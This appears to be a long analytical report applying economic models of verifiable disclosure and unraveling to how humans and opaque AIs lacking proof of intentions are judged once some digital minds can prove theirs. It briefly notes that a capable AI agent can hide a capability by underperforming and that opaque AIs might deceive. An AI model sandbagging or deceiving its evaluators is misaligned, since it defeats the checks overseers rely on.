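# Minds that cannot prove their intentions: how they are judged when others can

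## What it means for a mind to prove something about itself, and why silence can count against it

A mind proves something about itself when it gives others evidence that they can check and that it could not have given if the claim were false. People can prove some of their traits this way, as a pianist does when she proves she can play by playing. No one can yet prove an intention, because a person who means to keep a promise and a person who means to break it can say the same words. Digital minds may one day be able to, since they run as software that others could in principle read. Economists have studied since the early 1980s how people judge those who offer no evidence when evidence is possible. Their models are a natural place to start in asking how minds that cannot prove their intentions would be judged once others can.

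Suppose a company needs someone to run its payments for a year, and two candidates apply. One is a digital mind, which offers a proof that it will keep the deal, and the company can check the proof on its own computers. The other is a human bookkeeper who is completely honest but can only promise. What should the company conclude from her lack of proof?

There are reasons to expect something like the first candidate to exist eventually. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, predict that people will learn to engineer and inspect the motivations of AIs, and so obtain agents that reliably share their aims. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds a motive for building them: cooperation often fails because one side cannot trust the other to do its part, so a system that can make believable commitments is worth having. (The same ability also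 makes threats believable, which is less welcome.)

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, use "digital mind" more narrowly, only for computer systems capable of subjective experience. The 67 experts they surveyed gave a median probability of 50% that such a system would exist by 2050. The company can ask for proof from any system that makes deals and acts on them, whether or not that system feels anything.

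The terms used here come mostly from economics. The *sender* is the mind under judgment, and the *receiver* is whoever decides whether to trust it. *Proof*, or hard evidence, is a statement about the sender that the receiver can check and that the sender cannot make if it is false. *Silence* means offering no proof, whether the sender has none or is withholding it. The bookkeeper is silent in this sense even if she talks for an hour about her integrity, because a crook could give the same speech. The *prior* is what the receiver believes about a sender before seeing proof or silence.

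*Hotelling Lectures* (Lipman, 2023) points out that someone who can play the piano can prove it, but someone who cannot play has no way to prove that, because a good pianist could also sit at the keyboard and produce nothing. Similarly, a mind that has no proof of its intentions will often be unable to prove that it lacks such proof.

### How silence becomes the worst news

Suppose there are equal numbers of senders with quality 1, 2, 3 and 4, where quality is how much the receiver should trust them. Each sender knows its own quality, can prove it, and wants the receiver's estimate of it to be as high as possible. The receiver starts with an estimate of 2.5, the average.

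If everyone stays silent, the receiver estimates everyone at 2.5. Type 4 can raise its estimate to 4 by proving its quality. Once it does, the receiver knows that a silent sender is not a 4, and the average of the remaining types falls to 2. Type 3 now does better by proving its quality, and after that so does type 2.

| Types still silent | Estimate of a silent sender | Highest type that gains by proving |
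|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Economists call this *unraveling*. It ends with silence meaning quality 1, and type 1 gets the same estimate whether it speaks or not.

Two papers from 1981 established the result. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may be vague. If the label reads "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Neither vagueness nor silence helps the seller, because the buyer assumes the worst that is consistent with what the seller has disclosed. Grossman also stressed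 that the buyer needs no history with the seller to reason this way, which matters when someone meets an unfamiliar kind of mind.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" and proved that the salesman ends up disclosing everything relevant. He set aside outcomes in which the buyer resolves to ignore even precise information, since no buyer would want to do that. The four types illustrate the main argument of the proof. Each type can secure an estimate at least equal to its true quality by proving that quality, so the four estimates must be at least 1, 2, 3 and 4. A rational receiver is right on average, so the estimates must also average 2.5, which is the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each estimate must therefore equal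 the type's true quality.

### What the argument needs

Unraveling requires that every sender has proof, that everyone knows this, that disclosure is free, and that receivers draw the inference from silence.

The knowledge requirement is stronger than it looks. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so can always tell when the salesman is holding something back. He suggested, but did not explore, a model in which the buyer cannot check how much data the salesman has. Others have since built that model, which is the subject of "When the receiver cannot tell who lacks proof".

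Suppose the sender must pay a fee to prove its type, equal to 0.4 on the same scale as quality. Type 2 would net 1.6 by proving itself and 1.5 by staying silent alongside type 1, so it still prefers proof, and the chain runs to the bottom as before. If the fee rises to 0.6, type 2 would net only 1.4 from proof, so the chain can stop there, with types 1 and 2 both silent and earning 1.5. The result depends on the size of the fee relative to the gap between neighboring types. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes a case in which any fee at all prevents full disclosure, where the hidden fact is the age of the sender's information about a changing situation. The older the information, the less one more day matters, so the gaps between types eventually become smaller than any given fee.

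*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) reaches the opposite result for other cases. It shows that full disclosure can survive positive disclosure costs, especially when very bad outcomes are fairly common, because a sender will go to great lengths to avoid being mistaken for one of the worst. That condition may well describe trust in powerful agents, where the worst partner does far more harm than a mediocre one. If so, the modest effort of proving its intentions would do little to excuse a mind's silence.

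Everyday life gives some reason to doubt that the whole chain of inference holds. Philip Bond and Yao Zeng note in *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that firms do not reveal everything relevant to their value, defendants often choose silence, and politicians do not always release their tax returns. In their explanation, receivers still reason soundly, but a cautious sender that does not know what its audience wants may prefer silence because disclosure is risky. A politician's high income, for example, may look like success to one voter and privilege to another. The four-type example excludes this possibility by assuming that every receiver considers 4 the best.

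The example also assumes that a better estimate always benefits the sender. Lipman shows that this can fail when the receiver can only accept or reject. Suppose the company has one applicant and hires anyone it estimates at 2 or above. Since the average is 2.5, there is a stable outcome in which no applicant proves anything and the company hires anyway. Type 4 could prove its quality but would gain nothing, because it already has the job. With the same numbers, there is another stable outcome in which the company rejects anyone who does not prove a quality of at least 2. The model does not determine which outcome occurs, so much may depend on what people have come to expect. When two candidates compete for one job, as in the opening case, the higher estimate wins, so applicants again have a reason to prove their quality.

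### Minds with nothing to show

The bookkeeper has no proof, which violates the requirement that every sender has it. Grossman considered a similar case, a doctor who knows he is the best in existence but has no affordable way to prove it to a patient. In Bertomeu and colleagues' terms, having no evidence is equivalent to facing an infinite disclosure cost, so the bookkeeper is an extreme case of a sender who finds proof too expensive.

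Suppose a human bookkeeper's trustworthiness is 4, and that humans, like digital minds, are spread evenly over the four types from 1 to 4. If nobody can prove anything, which has roughly been the case with promises so far, the company estimates her at 2.5. She loses 1.5 because she cannot set herself apart from worse bookkeepers. Once digital minds arrive with proofs, the company gets used to treating silence as a sign of quality 1. If it judges her the same way, she loses another 1.5, though neither she nor any other human has done anything to cause it. The *silence penalty* is only this second loss. It equals the average trustworthiness of minds that have no proof, here 2.5, minus the trustworthiness the receiver assigns to a silent mind, here 1.

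A company would have no reason to penalize a digital mind for failing to prove its intentions if the company knew that the mind could not have had a proof. But if the company could not tell that mind apart from one with something to hide, it would have some reason to impose the penalty, and the strength of that reason can be calculated.

Biological humans are the obvious members of this group, though they may not always belong to it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest in passing that biotechnology might open human motivations to inspection as well. A brain emulation, which is a human mind running as software, might be as open to inspection as any other program. The division between minds that others can examine and minds that they cannot therefore need not match the division between machines and humans.

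Some AI architectures may be like the bookkeeper, because their workings are hard to check even when everyone involved wants them checked. Bostrom and Shulman are optimistic about inspection, but they allow that humans could struggle to verify that a trustworthy AI is trustworthy, especially one capable of sophisticated strategy. They add that non-transparent AIs might lie better than humans, and that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide. A receiver who took those points seriously might start with a lower prior for an opaque AI than for a human, even before considering whether the AI had stayed silent.

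Other minds have owners who keep them closed to inspection. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a trip. The agency built the agent and runs it for its own business, and the family cannot look inside. Proof might be available if the agency allowed it, but the agent may have had no say in that decision.

### Code, conduct and intention

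"Proof that it will keep the deal" could refer to several different things, and they are not equally hard to supply.

A proof might show the company *what code is running*. That is useful if someone trustworthy has already studied the program, and close to useless otherwise, since the company can know exactly which program it is using and still have no idea how that program will handle a forged invoice.

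A proof might instead concern *what a mind will do in a given situation*. Before each action, for example, the travel agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract: spend at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book no hotel rated below 7. A separate program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but lacks a qualifying rating, the program blocks the booking without examining the agent's internal workings or its reasons for choosing that hotel. Ciliberto and colleagues observe that people have always cooperated without knowing one another's intentions, relying on contracts and the institutions that enforce them.

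But whoever writes the contract won't foresee every case that comes up in a year of payments, so the company would also like to know what the mind intends. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagined finding this out for a brain emulation by making copies, putting them through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observing their software directly. The staged situations show how the copies behave, but the same behavior can come from different motives. Observing the software might get closer, but an observer would have to be able to recognize an intention in it. Even then the result could go out of date, since the copies' values may change as their experiences diverge. Shulman's remedy was for copies to consent to deletion after a limited time, which would be a demanding condition for a bookkeeping job.

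It is also somewhat unclear what a proof of intention would prove. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that whether an AI's behavior counts as strategic deception depends on what the AI believes, and that language models' beliefs shift easily with context. The models also tend to treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. If a system's aims change with the framing of the question, it may have no settled intention to prove.

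Intention is therefore the hardest of these to prove, and it is what the company most wants to know. Until the section "What AI systems can prove about themselves in 2026", this report assumes for the sake of argument that some digital minds can prove their intentions.

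## When the receiver cannot tell who lacks proof

Suppose the company cannot tell whether a silent applicant has no proof to give, like the human bookkeeper, or is withholding unfavorable proof. How far should the company trust the applicant?

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied a version of this problem in financial markets. Managers often withhold information, such as forecasts of annual earnings, that would move the share price if disclosed but would not affect the firm's future earnings. Because disclosure would not harm the firm, their silence is hard to reconcile with unraveling. One possible explanation is that investors do not know whether the manager has anything to disclose. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, showed that this doubt alone is enough to make managers disclose some of their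 news and withhold the rest.

### How the model works

The receiver knows how quality varies across senders, but not the quality of any particular sender. A share p of senders hold proof of their quality. The rest hold none and cannot show that they hold none. Whether a sender has proof is unrelated to its quality, so senders without proof are as trustworthy on average as everyone else. Showing proof takes no effort or money. A sender who has proof can show it or pretend to have none by staying silent, which is all a sender without proof can do.

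In the standard version of the model, a manager without proof has no news. The bookkeeper knows her own intentions, but Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that the model applies equally to someone who knows the truth and cannot credibly convey it. In both cases the receiver sees only silence, and has no reason to expect senders who lack proof to be better or worse than average.

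Let t be the receiver's estimate of a silent sender. A sender who can prove a quality above t gains by doing so. A sender whose proof would reveal a quality below t does better to keep quiet, because the receiver will then take it for a sender of quality t. The silent group therefore contains everyone without proof, plus everyone whose proof would put them below t. A rational receiver sets t equal to the average quality of that group, which economists write as t = E[quality | silence]. Written out in full, the condition is:

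t = [(1 − p) × μ + p × F(t) × E(quality | quality < t)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × F(t)]

μ is the average quality of all senders, and F(t) is the share of senders with quality below t. The first bracket is the total quality of the silent group, and the second is its size. The cutoff t appears on both sides because the receiver's estimate determines who hides, and those who hide lower that estimate.

Smith argues that some value of t always satisfies this condition. If t is the lowest possible quality, nobody hides, and the silent group has average quality μ, which is higher than t. If t is μ, every below-average sender with proof hides, so the silent group's average is lower than t. At some point between these values, t must equal the silent group's average, so the receiver always trusts a silent sender less than the average sender and more than the worst.

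There is also only one such value. Bertomeu and colleagues show this using the fact that a rational receiver's estimates, averaged over all senders, must equal μ. If two different values of t both satisfied the condition, no sender would do worse under the higher one and some would do better. The average estimate would then be higher under that value, which is impossible because it must equal μ under both.

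Unraveling stops partway here because senders without proof have to stay silent. Their presence leads the receiver to judge silent senders more favorably, so a sender with damaging proof can gain by staying silent too.

Such a sender may still come forward later. Jung and Kwon observe that when investors learn bad news from another source, a manager may disclose that things are less bad than they fear, which reveals that the manager had been withholding information. A digital mind with a provable quality of 0.35 might stay silent while the company rates silent minds at 0.41. If a scandal then lowered that rating to 0.2, the mind would produce its proof. The scandal would also lower the bookkeeper's rating, but the bookkeeper would have no proof to produce.

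### An even spread of quality

Let quality range evenly from 0 to 1, so that the average is 0.5. The share of senders below t is then t itself, and those who hide have an average quality of t/2. The condition becomes:

t = [(1 − p)/2 + p × t²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t]

Multiplying out gives p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0. The positive solution is t = s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − p). The share of all senders who stay silent is also s.

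Suppose there are 1,000 minds, half of them with proof of their quality, and the company begins by rating silent minds at 0.5. The 250 minds that can prove a higher quality do so. That leaves 500 minds without proof, averaging 0.5, and 250 with proof, averaging 0.25. The silent group now averages about 0.417, so minds that can prove a quality between 0.417 and 0.5 also do so. The average falls to 0.414 and stays there, with 207 minds still hiding their proof.

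| Share with proof (p) | Silent minds per 1,000 | Silent minds that are hiding proof | Trust in a silent mind | Silence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 707 | 207 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 316 | 216 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 99% | 100 | 90 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The average trustworthiness of minds without proof stays at 0.5 in every row, but they make up a smaller share of the silent group as p rises. The penalty for silence also grows faster as p approaches 1. It reaches 0.26 when 90% of minds have proof, and nearly doubles when the last 10% get it too.

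At p = 50%, the company rates each silent mind at 0.41, which is the silent group's true average. It underrates each of the 500 minds without proof by about 0.09, for a total of 43 points of trust, and overrates each of the 207 hiding minds by about 0.21, which also totals 43 points. The two totals match at any value of p, and Jung and Kwon's solution can be rearranged to express this balance.

The minds that gain from hidden inability are therefore the less trustworthy ones that could prove their quality and choose not to. They receive the trust that the minds without proof lose. At p = 99%, only ten in 1,000 minds lack proof, so the total transfer is only about 4 points. The small total does not mean the problem is going away, because each of those ten minds loses 0.41 points, far more than when fewer minds had proof.

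The penalty also depends on how much minds differ in quality. In Smith's example, quality follows a normal distribution, so for a given p the cutoff is a fixed number of standard deviations below the mean. Solving his equation gives about 0.28 standard deviations when half of senders have proof, and about 0.90 when 90% do. Doubling the spread of quality therefore doubles the penalty, although the same share of senders come forward. If minds that handle large sums or run critical systems vary more in how much good or harm they might do, the penalty for silence will be larger in those jobs.

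For a given average, the distribution of senders affects the penalty only through how many fall below the cutoff and how bad they are. This follows from rewriting the condition so that the penalty, μ − t, equals p/(1 − p) times the area under F up to t. Making excellent minds more varied would leave the penalty unchanged, but making the worst minds worse, with offsetting improvements at the top, would increase it.

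Smith suggests using the model where disclosure costs little and outsiders cannot tell whether the sender has anything verifiable. A drug company with a trial under way is a good example. Earnings forecasts are a weaker one, since it is hard to see how a firm could know nothing useful about its own earnings. By that standard, the model fits an unfamiliar AI architecture better than a human applicant, whose lack of proof the company may already understand. Receivers may also have partial knowledge. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, the cutoff falls as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has information. The section "When the inability is visible, and when it is chosen" covers receivers who know for certain.

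### Trustworthy or not

Often the company only wants to know whether a mind will keep the deal. Suppose that 80% of minds are trustworthy and 20% are not, and that a share p of each group could let the company inspect them. The trustworthy minds in that share prove that they are trustworthy. The untrustworthy ones decline. The silent group then consists of the trustworthy minds without proof and all the untrustworthy minds, so the chance that a silent mind is trustworthy is:

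0.8(1 − p) ÷ [0.8(1 − p) + 0.2]

Among the minds that offer no proof, 67% are trustworthy when half of the trustworthy minds can prove it, 29% when 90% can, and 4% when 99% can. Among the minds that the company could never have inspected, 80% are trustworthy in all three cases. The silence penalty is the difference between the two shares, which is 13, 51 and 76 percentage points.

With 1,000 minds and p = 90%, 720 minds prove they are trustworthy and 280 stay silent. Of the silent minds, 80 are trustworthy but have no proof, and 20 are untrustworthy and could not have let the company inspect them. The other 180 are untrustworthy and refused an inspection they could have allowed. If the company could identify those 180, its trust in the remaining 100 would return to 80%.

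Now suppose the company gains 1 from a deal with a trustworthy mind and loses 1 from a deal with an untrustworthy one. It should accept a silent mind if that mind is more than 50% likely to be trustworthy. Trustworthy and untrustworthy silent minds are equally numerous when 0.8(1 − p) = 0.2, or p = 75%. The company therefore accepts every silent mind when p is below 75% and refuses them all when p is above it.

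As the share of trustworthy minds with proof rose from zero to 74%, the company would trust the bookkeeper less and less but still hire her. At 76% it would turn her away. Just past the threshold, the company refuses nearly 200 trustworthy minds in every 1,000. That number falls to 80 when the share with proof reaches 90%, and to 8 at 99%.

The company's own earnings follow the same pattern. If it had the chance to deal with all 1,000 minds, it would earn 600 before any of them could prove anything (800 good deals minus 200 bad ones), and it would still earn 600 at p = 75%. Proof increases the company's earnings only by leading it to refuse silent minds. Once it does, it earns 720 at p = 90% and 792 at p = 99%.

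The larger the loss from a bad deal, the sooner the company starts refusing silent minds as proof spreads. If the loss is L instead of 1, it refuses them once p exceeds 1 − L/4. At a loss of 2, that happens when half of the trustworthy minds have proof, and at a loss of 3, when a quarter do. If the loss is greater than 4, the company would refuse an unproven mind even if no mind had proof. At a loss of only 0.2, it keeps accepting silent minds until p reaches 95%. Minds without proof would therefore tend to lose the potentially most damaging jobs first, and could go on doing low-stakes work for a long time.

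These thresholds assume that trustworthy minds show their proof. As in Lipman's example of a company with a single applicant, there is also a stable outcome in which nobody shows proof. The company's trust would then remain at 80%, and it would keep hiring even if p were 99%. That outcome would be much harder to sustain if digital minds routinely showed their proofs.

### What it means to expect more evidence

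In both examples a mind can prove either everything relevant or nothing. Real evidence is more likely to be partial. A mind might be able to prove which code it runs but not how it will treat a forged invoice, or it might have only a long record of past work.

Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, handles such cases by asking which senders can imitate which others. A sender can imitate anyone whose evidence it could match by leaving something out. A prosecutor with DNA evidence can pose as one with no evidence, for instance, but not the other way round. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents: a capable agent can hide a capability by underperforming, while an agent without that capability cannot necessarily fake it. (In that framework, an agent's objectives need not be verifiable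 at all.)

Rappoport compares two receivers with different beliefs, f and g, about senders in general. The first expects *more evidence* than the second if, whenever one kind of sender can imitate another, the first thinks the imitator is relatively more common than the second does. Formally, f(a)/f(b) is at least as large as g(a)/g(b) for every sender a that can imitate a sender b. In Dye's model, the only possible imitation is a sender with proof posing as one without it. Raising p from 50% to 90% multiplies by nine the ratio of senders with proof at each level of quality to senders without proof, so a receiver who believes the higher figure expects more evidence.

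Rappoport proves that, of two receivers, the one who expects more evidence is also more *skeptical*. Whatever evidence a sender has, this receiver's response is no better for the sender than the other's, and often worse. This holds for a broad class of receiver preferences. The converse also holds if both receivers consider the same kinds of sender possible. If one receiver's belief never leads to better responses for the sender, whatever the receiver's preferences, then that receiver must expect more evidence. The theorem applies to the stable outcome that is best for the receiver, which other economists have defended as the natural one to focus on.

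Criminal trials are an example. Rappoport cites a study by Shelton, Kim and Barak, who found that jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. A juror who thinks a laboratory can test almost anything will wonder why the prosecutor has shown no test, so the prosecutor would rather have a juror who expects little.

The theorem is easy to understand when proof is all or nothing. Senders who hide their proof are worse than average, so a receiver who thinks they are more common will judge silent senders more harshly. When there can be several pieces of evidence, the senders who stay silent may include some good ones, so it is less clear why expecting more evidence should always hurt the sender.

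Rappoport's example is a prosecutor who may have found one witness who saw the defendant commit the crime at 8 a.m., and perhaps another who saw the same crime at 11 a.m. One sighting strengthens the case, but two ruin it because they contradict each other. On a scale of how favorable the truth is to the prosecutor, no witness is worth 0.5, one sighting 0.6 and two sightings 0. If the three situations are equally common, prosecutors in all of them present nothing, and the jury values the case at about 0.37, the average of the three. A prosecutor with one sighting would do worse by presenting it, because the jury would suspect a second one and value the case at 0.3, the average of 0.6 and 0.

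If the jury expects more evidence, it moves some weight from no witness to one sighting, which is good for the prosecutor, and some from one sighting to two, which is bad. Rappoport shows that the bad effect is always at least as large. To see why, suppose a silent group is split in two, so that no one in the part with less evidence can imitate anyone in the other part. The part with less evidence must be at least as good, on average, as the whole group. Otherwise the members with more evidence would be better than the group average and could separate themselves by showing what they have. Moving weight toward senders with more evidence therefore cannot raise the average.

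As full proofs of intention become common, a mind that can prove only which code it runs also loses trust, because the company becomes more likely to suspect that it is withholding other evidence. A long record of good conduct can raise the same suspicion. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, considers a new hedge fund that traded privately before opening to investors and can choose how far back its published record begins. However many months the fund shows, investors can't rule out earlier losses. Jiang finds that the fund will sometimes disclose early losses it could have left out. If two starting dates make its record look equally good, the fund chooses the longer record, because funds with shorter histories could not have shown it. Similarly, a human bookkeeper with thirty years of references may be better off disclosing an awkward first year than starting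 her résumé after it.

Giving minds more evidence on average does not always make the company judge silence more harshly. Suppose that of 100 minds, 30 can prove nothing, 50 can prove one thing and 20 can prove two. A new inspection tool then lets 40 of the middle group prove a second thing. The average rises, but only 10 minds now have exactly one proof, while 30 still have none. The company therefore has less reason to suspect that a silent mind is hiding a single damaging proof, and under some preferences it would treat silence more kindly.

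If a tool instead gives complete proof to minds that previously had none, a mind that gains it always leaves those still without proof slightly worse off. If the mind is trustworthy, it shows its proof and the silent group loses a good member. If it is untrustworthy, it stays silent as before, but the group now includes one more mind that could have proved its intentions and did not. The mind need not intend this, and if it is trustworthy, it has an obvious reason to want the tool.

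Rappoport's comparison concerns what receivers believe, so exaggerating how many minds can prove their intentions can do the same damage as a real increase. If quality is again spread evenly and half of minds can prove their intentions, but the company believes that 90% can, it will rate silent minds at 0.24. Minds with proof will hide it only if their quality is below 0.24, so the silent group will actually average 0.43. The company will be turning away minds that are much better than it thinks. It could discover its mistake by hiring some of them, but not if it refuses every silent applicant. A vendor that overstates how many minds its inspection tools can handle may cause this sort of harm even if it sells none of them.

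The theorem does not imply that the spread of proof is bad for minds in general. Rappoport notes that senders can be better off on average if the real distribution of evidence changes together with the receiver's beliefs. In the example with an even spread, the average sender gets an estimate of 0.5 whatever p is, so proof changes who receives the trust but not the average estimate. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) find the same in their version of the model in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*.

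Rappoport's theorem also covers senders who disclose bad evidence out of honesty. Receivers judge silence less harshly if they think such senders are common, because they then expect fewer of the silent minds to be hiding something. In the case with 180 untrustworthy minds that refuse inspection, if half of them published their results by requirement or habit, the chance that a silent mind is trustworthy would rise from 29% to 42%.

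### When proof or concealment has a cost

In the cases so far, a mind could either prove its intentions without any burden or not prove them at all. Most minds would probably fall in between. Proving its intentions might require a digital mind to reveal its owner's trade secrets, pay an auditor or use a lot of computing power, and the company might not know how burdensome any of this would be.

Bertomeu and colleagues' model of random disclosure costs includes these cases. Each sender privately knows its quality and its cost of disclosure. It shows its proof if its quality minus the cost is at least as high as the receiver's estimate of a silent sender's quality. If the cost is the same for everyone, the result is the older models of costly disclosure, and if it is zero for some senders and infinite for the rest, the result is Dye's model. The general version allows any mixture of costs,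 including costs that depend on the sender's quality.

When showing proof has a cost, silence lowers a mind's rating less, because some better minds also stay silent. With quality again spread evenly and 90% of minds holding proof, the company rates a silent mind at 0.24 if showing proof is free. If half of the minds with proof face a cost of 0.3, and the company doesn't know which half, those minds show their proof only if their quality is above 0.60, and the rating of a silent mind rises to 0.30. If every mind with proof faces that cost, the rating rises to 0.35.

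The difference is larger when almost everyone has proof. At p = 99%, the same cost raises trust in a silent mind from 0.09 to 0.31. The estimate never falls below 0.3 in this example, even if every mind has proof, because mediocre minds stay silent when proof would gain them less than its cost of 0.3. Lowering the cost of verification is usually welcome, but it removes some of the protection that the cost gives to minds that cannot verify themselves.

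Penalizing concealment also helps minds without proof. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. If a mind with proof loses 0.3 by hiding it, and a mind without proof loses nothing, only the very worst minds still hide their proof. At p = 90%, trust in a silent mind again rises to 0.35. It rises here because bad minds leave the silent group, whereas it rises when proof is burdensome because better minds join that group.

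Kartik and colleagues explain why both work. As the cutoff for hiding rises from the bottom of the scale, the extra hiders at first pull down the average of the silent group. Once the cutoff passes that average, each extra hider is better than the group and pulls it up. When senders lose nothing by proving or concealing, the cutoff settles exactly where the average is lowest. If half of minds hold proof, for instance, a silent mind would get 0.43 if only minds below 0.2 hid and 0.44 if all minds below 0.7 did, but it gets 0.41 at the cutoff senders choose. This is therefore the worst arrangement for a mind that has no proof. A penalty for concealment would improve on it only if someone could find out who was concealing, and the penalty would have to spare people like the bookkeeper.

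Errors in reading proofs can have a similar benefit. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, find that when receivers are unsure who has information, more noise leads to more disclosure. A mediocre mind has more reason to come forward if the company might mistake it for a better one. Because these minds are worse than the silent group's average, trust in the remaining silent minds rises when they come forward.

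Disclosure costs can also allow more than one stable outcome. In one of Bertomeu and colleagues' examples, senders come from two overlapping populations and disclosure costs 3. The receiver's estimate of a silent sender could settle at about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8. The researchers argue for 5.8. If the receiver were using a lower estimate, silent senders could propose the higher one, and exactly the senders who would benefit from it would adopt it, which would make it accurate. This is encouraging for minds without proof, but it depends on whether the receiver is willing to reconsider an established habit.

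In theory, the bookkeeper has one more way to convince the company. Bertomeu and colleagues show that a sender without proof can reveal its quality by publicly burning money. If the company believes that anyone who burns 0.8 has a quality of 0.8, and likewise for every other amount, nobody gains by exaggerating, because the extra trust is worth exactly as much as the extra money burned. The bookkeeper could burn an amount equal to her true quality and the company would believe her, but her net benefit would be zero. That is worse than the 0.24 she would get by staying silent when 90% of minds have proof.

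Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to 19,060 yearly observations of firms whose managers could choose to publish an earnings forecast. Many managers published bad news, which the simple cutoff model rules out but random disclosure costs can explain. The estimated value of silence was 0.11 standard deviations below what analysts had expected, a small penalty in a setting where the average cost of disclosure appeared to be high. The researchers calculated this figure from the published forecasts, assuming that good and bad news balance out overall, and did not measure how share prices reacted. It is therefore an estimate of what investors should infer from silence. "Laboratory experiments on how people treat silence" examines whether people draw such inferences.

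## When the inability is visible, and when it is chosen

When 90% of minds have proof, the company rates the silent bookkeeper at 0.24 because it does not know why she is silent. If she comes to the interview in person, the company can see that she is human. If it also knows that no human can prove their intentions, it learns nothing from her silence, since she would have been silent whether or not she was honest. It then judges her at the average for humans, 0.5, and the silence penalty disappears. This is called *visible inability*, where the sender has no proof and the receiver knows that the sender could not have had any.

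Recognizing humans also changes how the company judges digital minds. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 minds are digital minds with proof and the other 100 are humans. While the company cannot tell them apart, the 216 digital minds with a quality below 0.24 stay silent and hide among the humans. Once it can, it knows that any silent digital mind is withholding proof, and unraveling continues until the company takes a digital mind's silence to mean a quality of 0. Each human gains 0.26, and the digital minds that had been hiding lose as much in total as the humans gain.

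Recognition helps these humans even if the company thinks poorly of humans in general. Digital minds hide only when their quality is below the silent group's average, so the humans in that group must be above it on average. If the company believed the average human's quality was only 0.2, it would rate an unrecognized silent mind at 0.13 and a recognized human at 0.2, though its low prior about humans would remain. Borjas and Goldberg, in *Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market*, summarize a model by Kenneth Arrow in which costly screening and different prior expectations about two groups are enough to produce different wages for equally productive workers.

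An AI that nobody can inspect does worse once the company recognizes humans. Suppose that only 80 of the 100 minds without proof are human, and the other 20 are AIs with architectures that resist inspection. Once the company takes the humans out of the silent group, only 20 of the remaining 920 minds lack proof, and its rating of a silent mind falls from 0.24 to 0.13. The 20 AIs are no less trustworthy than before, but their silence looks more suspicious because most of the minds that were unable to offer proof have left the group.

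### Proving that one is human

Over the internet, the company may not be able to see that the bookkeeper is human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an issuer, such as a government, check that someone is a real person and give that person at most one digital credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. They do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break modern cryptography.

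Adler and colleagues designed the credential to limit fake accounts and bots, but it would also help the bookkeeper. She cannot directly show that she has no proof of her intentions, so she would use the credential to prove that she belongs to a group whose inability to provide such proof is common knowledge.

*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) lets the holder add verified attributes such as age or institutional affiliation. The bookkeeper could then ask the company to judge her by the average for members of her professional body instead of the average for humans.

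A version of the credential already exists. World, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, photographs people's irises and issues an ID to each unique person. Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that since October 2026 companies using Zoom have been able to ask people on a call to prove with this ID that they are not deepfakes. Nearly 18 million people had verified themselves by June, or roughly one person in 450 (Fortune, 2026). Because so few people have the ID, a company has almost no reason to suspect someone who lacks it.

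Lacking a credential would be more suspicious if most people had one. Adler and colleagues cite the unraveling result when discussing AI agents whose owners could use a credential to show that a real person stands behind them. Others may assume that owners who don't do this have something to hide. The same applies to people. Suppose the 20 minds left behind in the earlier example are humans without credentials instead of opaque AIs. Their rating still falls from 0.24 to 0.13 when the other 80 humans get credentials. Some of the 20 might object to having their eyes scanned, and others might have no papers to show an issuer. Adler and colleagues note that around 850 million people have no official identification.

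The credential also depends on a reliable link between the person who holds it and the mind that does the work. Every digital mind with an unflattering proof would like to pass as human. If such minds could rent credentials for free, the credential holders would be the same mix as the silent minds were before, and the company would again rate them at 0.24. If the rent were equivalent to 0.3 on the quality scale, only the worst digital minds would rent one, and the rating would be 0.35. The rent has the same effect as the 0.3 penalty for concealment discussed earlier.

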